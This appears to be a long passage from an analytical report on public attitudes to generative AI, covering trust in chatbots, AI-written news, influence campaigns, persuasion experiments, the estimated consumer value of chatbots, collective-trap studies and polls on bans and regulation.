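Across the six countries in the Reuters Institute survey, 29% of people said they trust ChatGPT, 18% Gemini, 12% Copilot and 12% Meta AI. These figures are low partly because some people have never heard of the products. More people trust ChatGPT than distrust it in every country except Britain.

People are much more willing to trust an AI answer when it appears in a search engine. Of those who had seen such answers, 50% said they trust them, often because the answers are quick and draw on a lot of information. Many said they are more careful about health and politics, where they treat the AI answer as a starting point and then check other sources.

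Only 12% of respondents would be comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by humans. The share comfortable with AI's involvement rises to 21% if a human supervises the AI and 43% if a human does most of the work with some help from AI. The share of people who expect AI to make news less trustworthy is 19 percentage points higher than the share who expect the opposite. In Ofcom's survey, 56% of British adults said they trust AI-written news less than news written by people.

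These attitudes are hard to reconcile. When someone searches for news of yesterday's election, the summary at the top of the results is news written by AI, usually with no editor to check it. Comfort differs from trust, and people may dislike AI-made news because it threatens journalists' jobs or leaves nobody to hold responsible. Still, readers seem more suspicious of AI when it appears under a newspaper's name, where an editor may have checked it, than when it appears in a search engine.

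Plausible errors that nobody checks are therefore the one kind of false information that the public probably fears too little. Hardly anyone names these errors as a danger to society. Half of those who see AI search answers trust the answers, and more than a quarter rarely or never open the links. Neither the tests nor the surveys measured how many people believed a false answer, acted on it and came to harm, so they don't show how much damage the errors do.

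Courts are a partial exception, because opposing lawyers and judges have reason to look up every case that a lawyer cites. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred cases worldwide in which courts dealt with AI hallucinations in documents submitted to them, many of them invented precedents. Nobody knows how many similar errors go unnoticed in school essays, business reports or personal financial decisions, where no opponent is looking for them.

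### Telling real from generated

In February 2026, YouGov asked 2,014 British adults whether they could identify an article written at least partly by AI; 35% were confident that they could and 59% were not (YouGov). Among those who believed they had read such an article, about three in five were confident. Their confidence is weak evidence of ability, because people remember only the AI articles they recognised, or thought they recognised, and a reader fooled by every one would say they had never seen any.

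The evidence supports those who doubt that people can recognise generated material. In a 2024 review of 56 studies with more than 86,000 participants in total, covering text, images, sound and video, Alexander Diel and colleagues found that people correctly told real from generated material about 55.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. For text, the figure was 52%. Most of the fakes came from models that are now obsolete, so people would probably do no better today.

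However, people can fail to recognise AI-generated content without being deceived by it, as when they read an accurate weather report written by AI. They can also be deceived by a hoax that a human wrote. Readers can judge a claim without knowing whether AI wrote it, for example by checking whether a source they trust reports it too. Fakes do harm when they persuade people of something false that matters and enough people see them.

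### What influence campaigns have achieved

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough that officials publicly denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media appear to have drawn little attention.

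An official denial shows that a claim reached people in power and that they thought others might believe it, but it doesn't show how many people did believe it. The more successful campaign also relied on old methods, since a research centre with real employees gives a forged document credibility that ChatGPT can't. The Iranian results were similar. Publications ran articles under the names of invented journalists, while comments, which AI could produce in any quantity, went mostly unread.

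OpenAI's account can cover only the campaigns the company catches, and the company has an interest in showing that it catches them. It also cannot see what operators do with models they have downloaded to their own computers. Because a government's propagandists can use such models, blocking ChatGPT for the public would do little to stop them.

### Whether AI content changes beliefs or votes

Experiments show that AI-written propaganda can persuade people. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Josh Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) compared real articles from foreign propaganda campaigns with versions written by GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. The study included 8,221 Americans. Among those who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original. Even this early model was nearly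 as persuasive as human propagandists, at a fraction of the cost.

The same experiment shows why reach matters. Reading GPT-3's article raised agreement by 19 percentage points, so if 100,000 people read it, about 19,000 more would agree, at least for the moment. If 50 people read it, about 10 more would. The researchers gave every participant in the treatment groups an article to read, but a real campaign has to compete for attention online, and AI helps much less with that than with reducing the cost of writing articles.

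Conversations may be more persuasive. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters discuss an election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These effects are large compared with those of political advertising.

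Most of what the chatbots told those voters was true, so the result is mainly evidence that chatbots can argue well. A related experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, gives more cause for concern because the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their theory with a chatbot. This reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later.

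Researchers have so far shown less harm to elections than the public fears. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, counted 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation during the 2024 British general election, and 11 during that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that these cases had changed the results.

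That conclusion is weaker than a finding of no effect. Nobody can rerun an election without the fakes to compare the results. A fake that swayed one voter in 500 could decide a very close race without showing up in a poll with a three-point margin of error. The 2024 counts also predate much better tools for making video, and they include only fakes that somebody identified as AI.

### Fakes that do harm without deceiving, and the cost of suspicion

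Some of the worst fakes do harm while deceiving few people or none. A fabricated sexual image humiliates the woman it shows even if every viewer knows it is false, and governments that have blocked a chatbot over such images did not have to show that anyone was fooled. In fraud, deceiving one person can be enough. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants, including a senior executive, were AI imitations. Surveys about "fake news" don't measure either harm, and studies of elections were not designed to.

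Fear of fakes can also do harm by leading people to reject true information. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines with and without a label saying that AI had generated them. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article with no human involved.

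This is a problem for one of the most popular remedies, disclosing the use of AI. In the YouGov poll, 91% of Britons wanted journalists to disclose when AI had written an article without a human editor, 80% wanted disclosure even when an editor had been involved, and 49% wanted it when AI had only checked an article for errors. A rule requiring disclosure for error checking could put a warning on an accurate story because a reporter had used a spelling tool, while a forger would leave the label off.

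## What people would pay to keep chatbots or to be rid of them

People can worry about a harm without being willing to give anything up to prevent it. Two findings from 2026 come closer to measuring what chatbots are worth to the public, but they seem to conflict. In a YouGov poll published in June, 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, according to TechRadar's *It's not just you*. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the average American user in March would want $124.50 to go without it for a month.

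The results come from different countries, but they differ more in who answered and what they were choosing. YouGov asked adults in general, including people who never use AI, about removing it for everyone. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues asked only users, and only about giving it up themselves. A person could demand payment to be the only one giving up ChatGPT and still prefer that nobody had it.

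### Who would get rid of generative AI

Another 22% of Britons in the YouGov poll were undecided, which leaves about 36% who would keep generative AI. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 55% would get rid of it, a larger share than in any older group, and 27% would not. This is consistent with the pessimism of young adults in American surveys.

TechRadar gives neither the exact question nor the number of respondents. The wording matters because "if they could" invites people to imagine that generative AI simply disappears, which TechRadar's headline compares to clicking one's fingers. They don't have to think about enforcement or evasion, as they would when judging a law. Respondents also give up nothing by answering, so a mild dislike counts as much as a strong one. TechRadar also reports that Britons' views of ChatGPT were largely positive, so some people may like the product and still regret the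 technology.

Many of the 42% might lose little if generative AI disappeared. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 37% of British adults said they never use AI. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics found that 41% did not think AI could have a positive impact on their lives, while 29% thought it could improve their access to learning and 25% thought it could make their job easier. The surveys don't show how many of the people who don't use AI or expect no benefit from it are among the 42%, but non-users are unlikely to account for the whole result. Half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, and young people, who are the most eager to be rid of it, are among its heaviest users.

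### How to price a free product

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so their spending is a poor measure of how much they benefit. Economists instead estimate willingness to accept, the smallest payment people would take to go without chatbots for a set time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 1,908 after checking the data. They turned away anyone who had never used generative AI, but about 15% of the participants had used it only once or twice.

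A computer randomly assigned each participant one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. Participants then said whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for that sum. Answering yes or no is easier than naming a price, but it reveals little about any one person, since someone who refuses $20 might accept $25 or might want $2,500.

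The researchers therefore compared the groups who had received different offers. Higher offers attract more acceptances, and the team fitted a smooth curve to the shares. In a simplified form, the curve is

share of users who refuse a payment of *p* = 1 / (1 + (*p*/*m*)^*b*).

Here *m* is the median, the payment that half of users would refuse, and *b* determines how quickly refusals fall as the payment rises. The median in March 2026 was $11.40. The mean is the area under the curve up to $500, which one can think of a dollar at a time. If 29% of users would refuse $100, then 29% value a month's access at more than $100, and the hundredth dollar adds 29 cents to the average. Adding up every dollar from the first to the five-hundredth gives $124.50. The published median and mean together imply that *b* is about 0.41, which gives these shares:

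| Payment for a month without AI tools | Users who would refuse it, by the fitted curve |
| --- | --- |
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

To get a national total, the researchers took the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 and another team's estimate that 56% of adults use generative AI, which gives about 115 million users. The annual value to users is then

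$124.50 × 115 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion.

The same calculation for July 2025, with a mean of $98 and 99 million users, gives $116 billion. The median was $3.40 that month, although the paper also gives it as $2.27, and it then rose faster than the mean. In a smaller survey of 502 people in late 2024, the median was 52 cents. The researchers estimate the companies' worldwide consumer revenue at $14.2 billion in 2025, so by their estimate users keep most of the value chatbots create for them.

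### A minority of users accounts for most of the value

The mean is about eleven times the median because some users value chatbots far more than others do. The fitted curve implies that 27% of users would give them up for $1. The 29% who would refuse $100 account for more than 90% of the $172 billion.

How often people use AI is the best predictor of how much they value it. With other characteristics held equal, regular users' median valuation is $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users, and using AI for work adds $9.10. Older users also value it more than younger users with similar habits. This fits YouGov's finding that young people are the most eager to be rid of generative AI, though the two studies cover different countries.

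When valuations are this unequal, a poll and a dollar total can lead to opposite decisions. If six out of ten people would each pay $5 a month to have chatbots gone, three don't care, and one would need $200 a month to give them up, removal wins a vote by six to one. But the six would pay only $30 a month between them, so removal would produce a net loss of $170 a month. Neither method is obviously right. A vote ignores how much the one user would lose, while a dollar total tends to give more weight to people with more money, although income was only weakly related to how much users valued AI in this study.

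The total also depends heavily on the researchers' cap on individual valuations. With a cap of $100 instead of $500, the same curve would give a mean of about $39 and a total of about $53 billion. With a cap of $1,000, the mean would be about $200 and the total about $280 billion, provided that the curve still held beyond the highest offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their $500 cap conservative because 12% of respondents rejected even that much. But the curve implies that about 18% would reject it, so it may overstate refusals at high offers, and each extra percentage point of refusals between $100 and $500 adds $4 to the mean. The median of $11.40 doesn't depend on the cap, so it is a much firmer figure than the $172 billion total.

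### What the valuation leaves out

Nobody in the study received the money or lost access to a chatbot, and people may answer differently when the offer is real. Participants also decided quickly, taking a median of 3 minutes 15 seconds to complete the whole survey. The researchers expect the resulting bias to be similar in both surveys, so they are more confident in the growth than in the level. The estimate could also be too low, because people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give up AI for a year, and they may have forgotten the AI built into search engines and other services.

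More importantly for the case for restriction, the estimate covers only what users gain for themselves. A student who would refuse $100 to give up ChatGPT because it writes his essays adds to the total, and the researchers subtract nothing for the classmate whose honest work now looks worse. So does someone who uses a chatbot to forge letters. Users can't put a price on lost learning that they haven't noticed, and the researchers count non-users as zero even if they would pay to have chatbots gone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is "not a full welfare analysis". They leave out companies' profits, addiction, the loss or gain of expertise, and any effect on the pace of scientific discovery, some of which could favour chatbots.

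The study therefore roughly estimates the benefit to users but not the harm. Spread over all Americans aged 18 to 64, $172 billion is about $835 each per year. Anyone who thinks chatbots do more harm than good must believe, in effect, that the harm exceeds this amount plus any benefits the estimate omits. Many people might believe this if they thought about jobs or elections, but they would be guessing.

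The figure also doesn't apply to a block on a single product. The researchers found no significant difference in how much users of different chatbots valued access, and people who used several did not value it more, which suggests that the products are close substitutes. A ChatGPT user who could switch to Gemini would probably lose far less than $124.50 a month.

Finally, each participant considered giving up AI while everyone else kept it. Whether others keep it makes no difference to a cook who uses a chatbot for recipes, but it could matter a great deal to a student who uses one mainly because the rest of the class does.

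### How a product can trap its users

Suppose two students compete for grades, and each outcome has a score for each student that covers everything they care about, including their rank and what they learn. If neither uses a chatbot, each scores 10. If only one uses it, that student scores 12 and the other scores 6. If both use it, each scores 8, because neither has an advantage and both have learned less.

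| Student's own score | Classmate doesn't use a chatbot | Classmate uses one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't use a chatbot | 10 | 6 |
| Uses a chatbot | 12 | 8 |

Using the chatbot adds two points to a student's score whether or not the classmate uses it, so both students use it and score 8. Each would have scored 10 if neither had used it, but a student who gives it up alone drops from 8 to 6. Both would be better off with a rule against the chatbot, and they can use it every day and support such a rule without being hypocrites.

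Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They distinguish two measures of a product's value. The usual one compares using the product with giving it up while others keep using it. In the example, that is 8 − 6, so each student appears to gain 2 points from the chatbot. The other compares the present situation with one in which the product doesn't exist, which is 8 − 10, so each student actually loses 2 points. The Stanford-led team used the first measure, so its method would record a benefit in this classroom even though both students would prefer the chatbot not to exist.

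The difference arises because other people's use makes life worse for anyone who abstains. This makes it a trap rather than a bad habit, since both students would end up with 8 each even though they think clearly and have perfect self-control.

The conclusion depends on the scores assumed. If chatbots helped students learn, so that each scored 11 when both used them, a ban would lower each student's score by a point. A badly enforced ban can also hurt the students it should protect. If one student obeys the ban and the other secretly breaks it, the honest student scores 6, less than the 8 both would get without a ban. Researchers have to measure whether a product is a trap, and their method comes from studies of social media.

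### The test on TikTok and Instagram

In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues used real money in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first measured how much students wanted to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed online. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.

The researchers then described a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the same university if they recruited two thirds of the students there. Students wanted less money to leave when they knew that the researchers had asked the other participants to deactivate too, $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Finally, the students put a value on having everyone's account deactivated, including their own. On average, they were willing to pay $24 to be rid of TikTok and $6 to be rid of Instagram. By this measure, 60% of active TikTok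 users and 46% of active Instagram users would be better off if the product did not exist.

When the researchers repeated the procedure for navigation apps, the value stayed positive, so it is unlikely that the questions push people towards negative answers or that students simply dislike technology companies. Users who preferred a world without their platform most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. The results come from college students, to whom social life on these platforms may matter more than it does to other people. But even the large-scale plan would have left many people outside the university online, so the researchers think they understated how much users would gain if the platforms disappeared completely.

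### Parents, teenagers and the fear of falling behind

The closest study of AI, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), concerns schoolwork. It asked parents of 13- to 18-year-olds, because parents often decide which tools a teenager may use. The two main experiments, in spring 2025, included 1,992 parents recruited through Prolific. The first involved 993 parents in the United States, and the second added parents from Britain and Canada.

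Each parent stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading chatbot, worth $60, for their teenager. One in every 100 participants would receive either the subscription or a cash bonus of random size. Parents got the subscription if their stated price was higher than the bonus, and the cash otherwise. Parents therefore did best by stating the subscription's true value to them. A parent who values it at $25 but says $40 may get the subscription instead of $35 in cash. If the same parent says $10, they may get $15 in cash instead of a subscription they value more.

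Parents gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers would use the price given for the percentage closest to the actual one. The price rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of extra use by other teenagers, or by about $11 (more than 60%) between 20% and 80% use.

The researchers also told all the parents in the first experiment that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. A randomly chosen half also read about the Turkish trial, in which practising with an unrestricted chatbot had lowered students' exam scores. On average, this half then expected AI to damage students' thinking skills, while the other parents still expected a benefit.

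The warning had almost no effect on how much parents were willing to pay, and that amount still rose about as much with other teenagers' use. But 57% of parents who had read the warning would prefer that no student was allowed to use AI tools, compared with 44% of those who had not. In the second experiment, which did not mention the short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more, but its effect was still small compared with that of other teenagers' use.

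This is what we would expect if parents felt caught in a trap. A mother who learns that AI may harm her son's reasoning still has to consider his grades this year, which depend partly on what his classmates do. When the researchers asked parents who favoured a ban why they let their own teenagers use AI, about 20% mentioned the danger of falling behind, the most common reason. One wrote, "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers." In the first experiment, 77.6% of parents agreed that AI tools would help their child now but worried about the long-term effects.

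Pressure to keep up is a more likely explanation than parents treating other families' choices as evidence that AI is good. The team tested the second explanation in October 2025 by telling some parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that 80% did, both figures drawn from real survey samples. Parents who heard the higher number did not rate the product significantly better or consider knowledge of AI significantly more important for their child's future, and they were no less likely to want a ban. However, with 674 parents, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

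The study has other weaknesses. Parents filled in all four prices on the same screen, which may have led some to think the prices should differ. About half of those who tried the comprehension question failed it and could not continue, so the results come from unusually careful participants. Nearly all the teenagers had already used AI, and free versions were available, so the prices measure the appeal of a better chatbot more than the value of having one at all. Wanting a ban also cost the parents nothing, unlike asking for the subscription.

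The question about a ban was also very broad. Parents were warned about unrestricted chatbots but then had to choose between allowing AI tools and returning to the way students learned before them. The researchers point out that in the Turkish trial, a chatbot designed to guide students towards the answer did little or no lasting harm. Some of the 57% might have preferred such a tutor to a ban if the question had offered it. The researchers recommend that schools combine suitable AI tools with limits on unrestricted ones, because warning families individually is unlikely to change what they do.

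### Whether chatbots in general are a trap

No published study seems to have measured whether chatbots as a whole are a trap, meaning a product people use because others do but would prefer nobody had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked users how much they would need to be paid to give up AI while others kept it, but not how much they would need if everyone gave it up. YouGov asked about removing generative AI for everyone but attached no price, and the published figures don't separate users from non-users. The study of parents shows that people will pay more for AI when others have it and that many would prefer a ban, but it doesn't estimate how much a ban would be worth to them.

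Researchers could adapt the social media method by offering students money to give up chatbots while other students keep using them, and then asking how much they would want to be paid, or would pay, if their whole university gave them up. Realistic answers would be harder to get from working adults, because they compete with people in other cities and countries, and no research team could credibly promise to switch off chatbots for all of them.

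The result would probably depend on what people use chatbots for. In the American valuation study, 83% of users looked for information with AI and 55% asked for practical guidance. These uses resemble navigation apps, since someone who asks how to mend a tap loses nothing when a neighbour asks too. People who used AI for information, practical guidance or technical help valued it more than other users, while using it for writing made no significant difference. This is some evidence that chatbots are not mainly a trap. But almost half of the users also used AI for their jobs, and some of the benefit there may come from outdoing colleagues or rival applicants. Many of the Dartmouth students also felt pressure to keep up with classmates who use it.

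Where a trap exists, a rule can free people from it only if the rule also covers their competitors. A teacher who bans chatbots in one class can spare the students from having to use them to keep up with each other. But those students still compete for university places with applicants whose schools allow chatbots, so a stricter rule in one school could hurt their chances of admission even if they learn more.

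## Polls on bans and other restrictions

In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, Ipsos asked 1,008 Americans about two possible rules for AI. *How do Americans feel about generative AI?* (Jackson, Feldman and Mendez, 2023) reports that 80% supported making companies disclose when they had used AI to create content, while 44% supported having the government temporarily ban AI systems "until they are better understood". Ipsos concluded that Americans wanted some regulation but no bans.

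That is a fair description of the majority, but 44% is a lot of support for shutting down a whole technology, even temporarily. Most of these people had probably never tried generative AI, since only 16% of Americans said they had used it. Just over half (53%) thought AI companies were responsible for making AI accurate and harmless, although 75% had little or no trust in them to develop it carefully.

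Most Americans think the government is doing too little to regulate AI. In a survey of 1,320 randomly recruited adults in June and July 2026, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who think the government isn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Neither question was about a particular restriction.

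### From labels to prohibition

Other polls cover particular restrictions. Change Research's *80% Support Banning or Restricting Phones in Schools* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 2,006 American registered voters that also covered students' use of AI. Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids* reports that the polling company Leger questioned 1,848 Canadians online about age limits in May 2026. MacKenzie's *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds* reports a February 2025 poll of more than 2,000 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

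The Future of Life Institute (2025), which called for the six-month pause in 2023, asked American adults about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, reports results from many other polls in its memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

| Restriction | Who answered | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels on AI-generated content (Jackson and colleagues, for Ipsos) | US adults, April 2023 | 80% |
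| Disclosure of generative AI in political advertising (Public Citizen, citing YouGov) | US voters, August 2024 | 87% |
| Not letting students use AI to write assignments or produce answers (Change Research) | US registered voters, July 2026 | 85% |
| Parental permission before a minor uses a chatbot (Public Citizen, citing Echelon Insights) | US parents, February 2026 | 79% |
| No romantic or erotic chatbots for under-16s (MacKenzie) | US registered voters, February 2025 | 82% |
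| No AI chatbots for under-16s (Narcity, on Leger's poll) | Canadians, May 2026 | 69% |
| An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe (Public Citizen, citing the Future of Life Institute) | US adults, October 2025 | 64% |
| A temporary ban on AI systems (Jackson and colleagues, for Ipsos) | US adults, April 2023 | 44% |
| Never developing expert-level AI (Public Citizen, citing the Future of Life Institute) | US adults, October 2025 | 17% |

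The table mixes countries, years and kinds of sample, so small differences between its rows mean little. But the overall decline in support is too large to dismiss. About four in five people support labels and rules for children, while fewer than half support even a temporary general ban. No recent poll found a majority for removing generative AI, and the highest figure was YouGov's 42% of Britons.

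Public support for a restriction depends on what it forbids as well as how strict it is. A complete ban on romantic chatbots for under-16s is more popular than a ban on all chatbots for that age group. Many voters dislike romantic chatbots regardless of who uses them, and 61% in the same poll thought it unacceptable for companies to offer them at all.

Voters make similar distinctions about schools. In the Change Research survey, 63% supported letting students use AI to understand a topic, 56% to check grammar or fix mistakes in their own writing, 52% to study for a test and 49% to brainstorm. Only 12% supported letting them use it to write assignments or produce answers. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed. The high school students in the 2024 cheating study made much the same distinction. A complete ban on AI in schools would forbid several uses that more voters support than oppose.

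Another popular idea is to keep people in charge of important decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* finds that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that people are much less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them. Even before ChatGPT was released, 69% of Americans said they would limit the use of AI in hiring, according to a December 2021 poll that Public Citizen cites.

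### Age limits and the undecided

Leger found almost the same support for keeping under-16s off chatbots (69%) as for keeping them off social media (70%). Sixty per cent were not confident that online platforms could check ages and enforce a ban, so at least 29% supported a chatbot ban without being confident that platforms could enforce it. Just under 40% worried that a ban would deprive young people of useful tools for learning, communication or creativity. Canadians with children under 16 were somewhat more likely than others to oppose age limits (27% compared with 20%).

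*Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) reports a Pew survey that asked 9,750 American adults about such a ban and offered "not sure" as an answer. Support was 56%, opposition was 21%, and 23% were not sure. Among those who took a side, 73% were in favour. Because a "not sure" option can lower headline support, Americans and Canadians may differ less than the headline figures of 56% and 70% suggest. American parents were more likely than other adults to support the ban, the reverse of the Canadian result.

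The milder rule was more popular here too. In Pew's survey, 85% supported requiring a parent's consent before a minor opens a social media account. These results are about social media, and opinions about chatbots could differ, particularly among parents who think chatbots help with schoolwork.

### Slowing development

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its September 2026 poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. Later that month, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 randomly recruited adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% considered AI's development in the United States too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% considered it too slow.

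Some people who think AI is developing too fast may not want the government to intervene. People can also want AI to slow down but feel they have to use it. Public Citizen cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI's development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it, so at least 42% must have agreed with both. They resemble the parents who wanted no student to use AI but let their own teenagers use it.

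Warnings that AI could escape human control or even cause human extinction dominated AI news in the autumn of 2026. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note that even the leaders of companies developing the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown. These warnings might explain the 64%.

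Earlier polls make that unlikely. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, months before the autumn's warnings. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May.

Pew's 63% may understate how many people would have said "too quickly" if made to choose, because 16% said they were not sure. AP-NORC's published answers include almost no undecided respondents. Without the "not sure" group, Pew's figure would be 75%. These polls show no sign that the warnings increased the number of people who think AI is moving too fast, although results from different pollsters are not a true trend. The warnings may also have made existing supporters of a slowdown feel more strongly or given them new reasons.

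### The harms behind the support

The Annenberg survey asked what effect AI would have on six areas of life over the next ten years.

| Area | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 12% |
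| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% |
| Education and skill development | 40% | 29% |

Half the public worries about false information, but more people worry about each of privacy, children's safety and jobs. The fewest worry about education, and frequent AI users are more hopeful than fearful about it, by 44% to 31%. "Education" covers much more than cheating, so someone might expect AI to improve teaching and still want teachers to punish students who submit AI-written essays.

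AP-NORC's list included loss of human control, which Annenberg's did not. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that much importance to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competition with China. AP-NORC's reported list did not include false information or cheating.

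A person can have several of these fears at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*. If he wants AI slowed down, a poll can't easily measure how much each fear contributes to that wish.

Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington, disagrees with some headlines about which fear is strongest. Its memo *Proceed with Caution* finds that voters worry far more about immediate, practical risks than about abstract threats. Job losses are an immediate, practical risk, as are many dangers to children. Loss of control over AI seems to be an abstract threat, yet it ranked first in AP-NORC's polling. The results are easier to reconcile if people who seldom think about losing control of AI still consider preventing it important when a pollster mentions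 it.

People raise false information as a worry without being prompted. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* describes a poll that let people answer freely. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. Because people named a lack of regulation as a separate worry, some may want rules without having a particular harm in mind.

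### The missing link between harms and restrictions

Few polls connect a particular harm to a particular restriction. Pollsters usually measure worry in one question and support for rules in another, then publish the two totals side by side. If 51% expect AI to make news less accurate and 68% want more regulation, readers can't tell from those totals how many of the people who want regulation also expect less accurate news.

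The polls cover election fakes better than any other harm. In the August 2024 YouGov poll on political advertising that Public Citizen cites, 78% of voters wanted to ban misleading AI-made posts about candidates for federal office if the purpose was to sway an election or raise money. The question mentioned both the harm and the remedy, so fear of fakes probably explains much of this support. These voters could want deceptive posts removed without wanting chatbots restricted. None of these polls included a question about restricting chatbots because of hallucinations.

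The Change Research survey comes closest to measuring support for restrictions on cheating, with 85% of voters opposed to AI writing students' assignments or producing their answers. But the published results don't show whether these voters object to the dishonesty or the lost learning, or whether they want a law, a school rule or just an individual teacher's disapproval.

Leger did not ask Canadians why they were worried about chatbots and children. Andrew Enns, an executive at the company, guessed at two reasons. American courts had recently found Meta and Google liable for harms to children, and a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had raised questions about the attacker's use of ChatGPT. Neither reason involves cheating or false information.

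The evidence on jobs is slightly better. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) covers a March YouGov survey of 2,500 adults. People who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to say it should be restricted. This connects fear of job losses to support for restrictions, but people who are generally pessimistic about AI would probably give both answers even without a particular concern about work.

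A 2023 Ipsos question combined two harms in one answer, so its results can't show whether either is linked to support for restrictions. In the poll, 75% of Americans thought unchecked AI causing "disinformation and economic chaos" was a greater threat than government rules slowing American progress. Someone worried only about the economy had to choose the same answer as someone worried only about disinformation.

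### How Public Citizen uses polls

Public Citizen opens its April 2026 memo by saying that American voters in both parties "support aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". It bases this on dozens of polls, most by well-known firms. Many of the memo's figures are accurate, and the Quinnipiac result it cites on insufficient regulation has since risen five points.

The "prohibition" half of the sentence has little support. The closest result in the memo is the Future of Life Institute's finding that 17% of adults think expert-level AI should never be developed. Another 40% would halt its development until somebody proves it safe and controllable, and some of them may expect developers to meet that condition. Public Citizen adds the two groups together and reports that 57% "reject" developing such AI "under current conditions". The 64% who want an immediate pause are also referring to advanced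 AI, so they could include people who want to keep today's chatbots.

The word "prohibition" may have come from the institute, whose web address for the survey refers to "regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI". Public Citizen's summary drops "superhuman". A statement that people want "regulation or prohibition" is also true even if nearly all of them want only regulation.

The heading "80% of Voters Say Go Slow on AI Development" in Public Citizen's memo refers to a Fox News poll from December 2025. Voters chose between a careful approach, to manage potential risks to the United States, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025). Neither option was a ban. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. The phrase "go slow" comes from Fox's own headline, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, but some of these voters may have wanted more safety tests without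 wanting progress to slow much.

News outlets make the same kind of change. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults, in which 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". This wording makes slowness sound attractive by pairing it with getting AI right. It also doesn't measure whether people think AI is now advancing too quickly, which is the claim in the headline.

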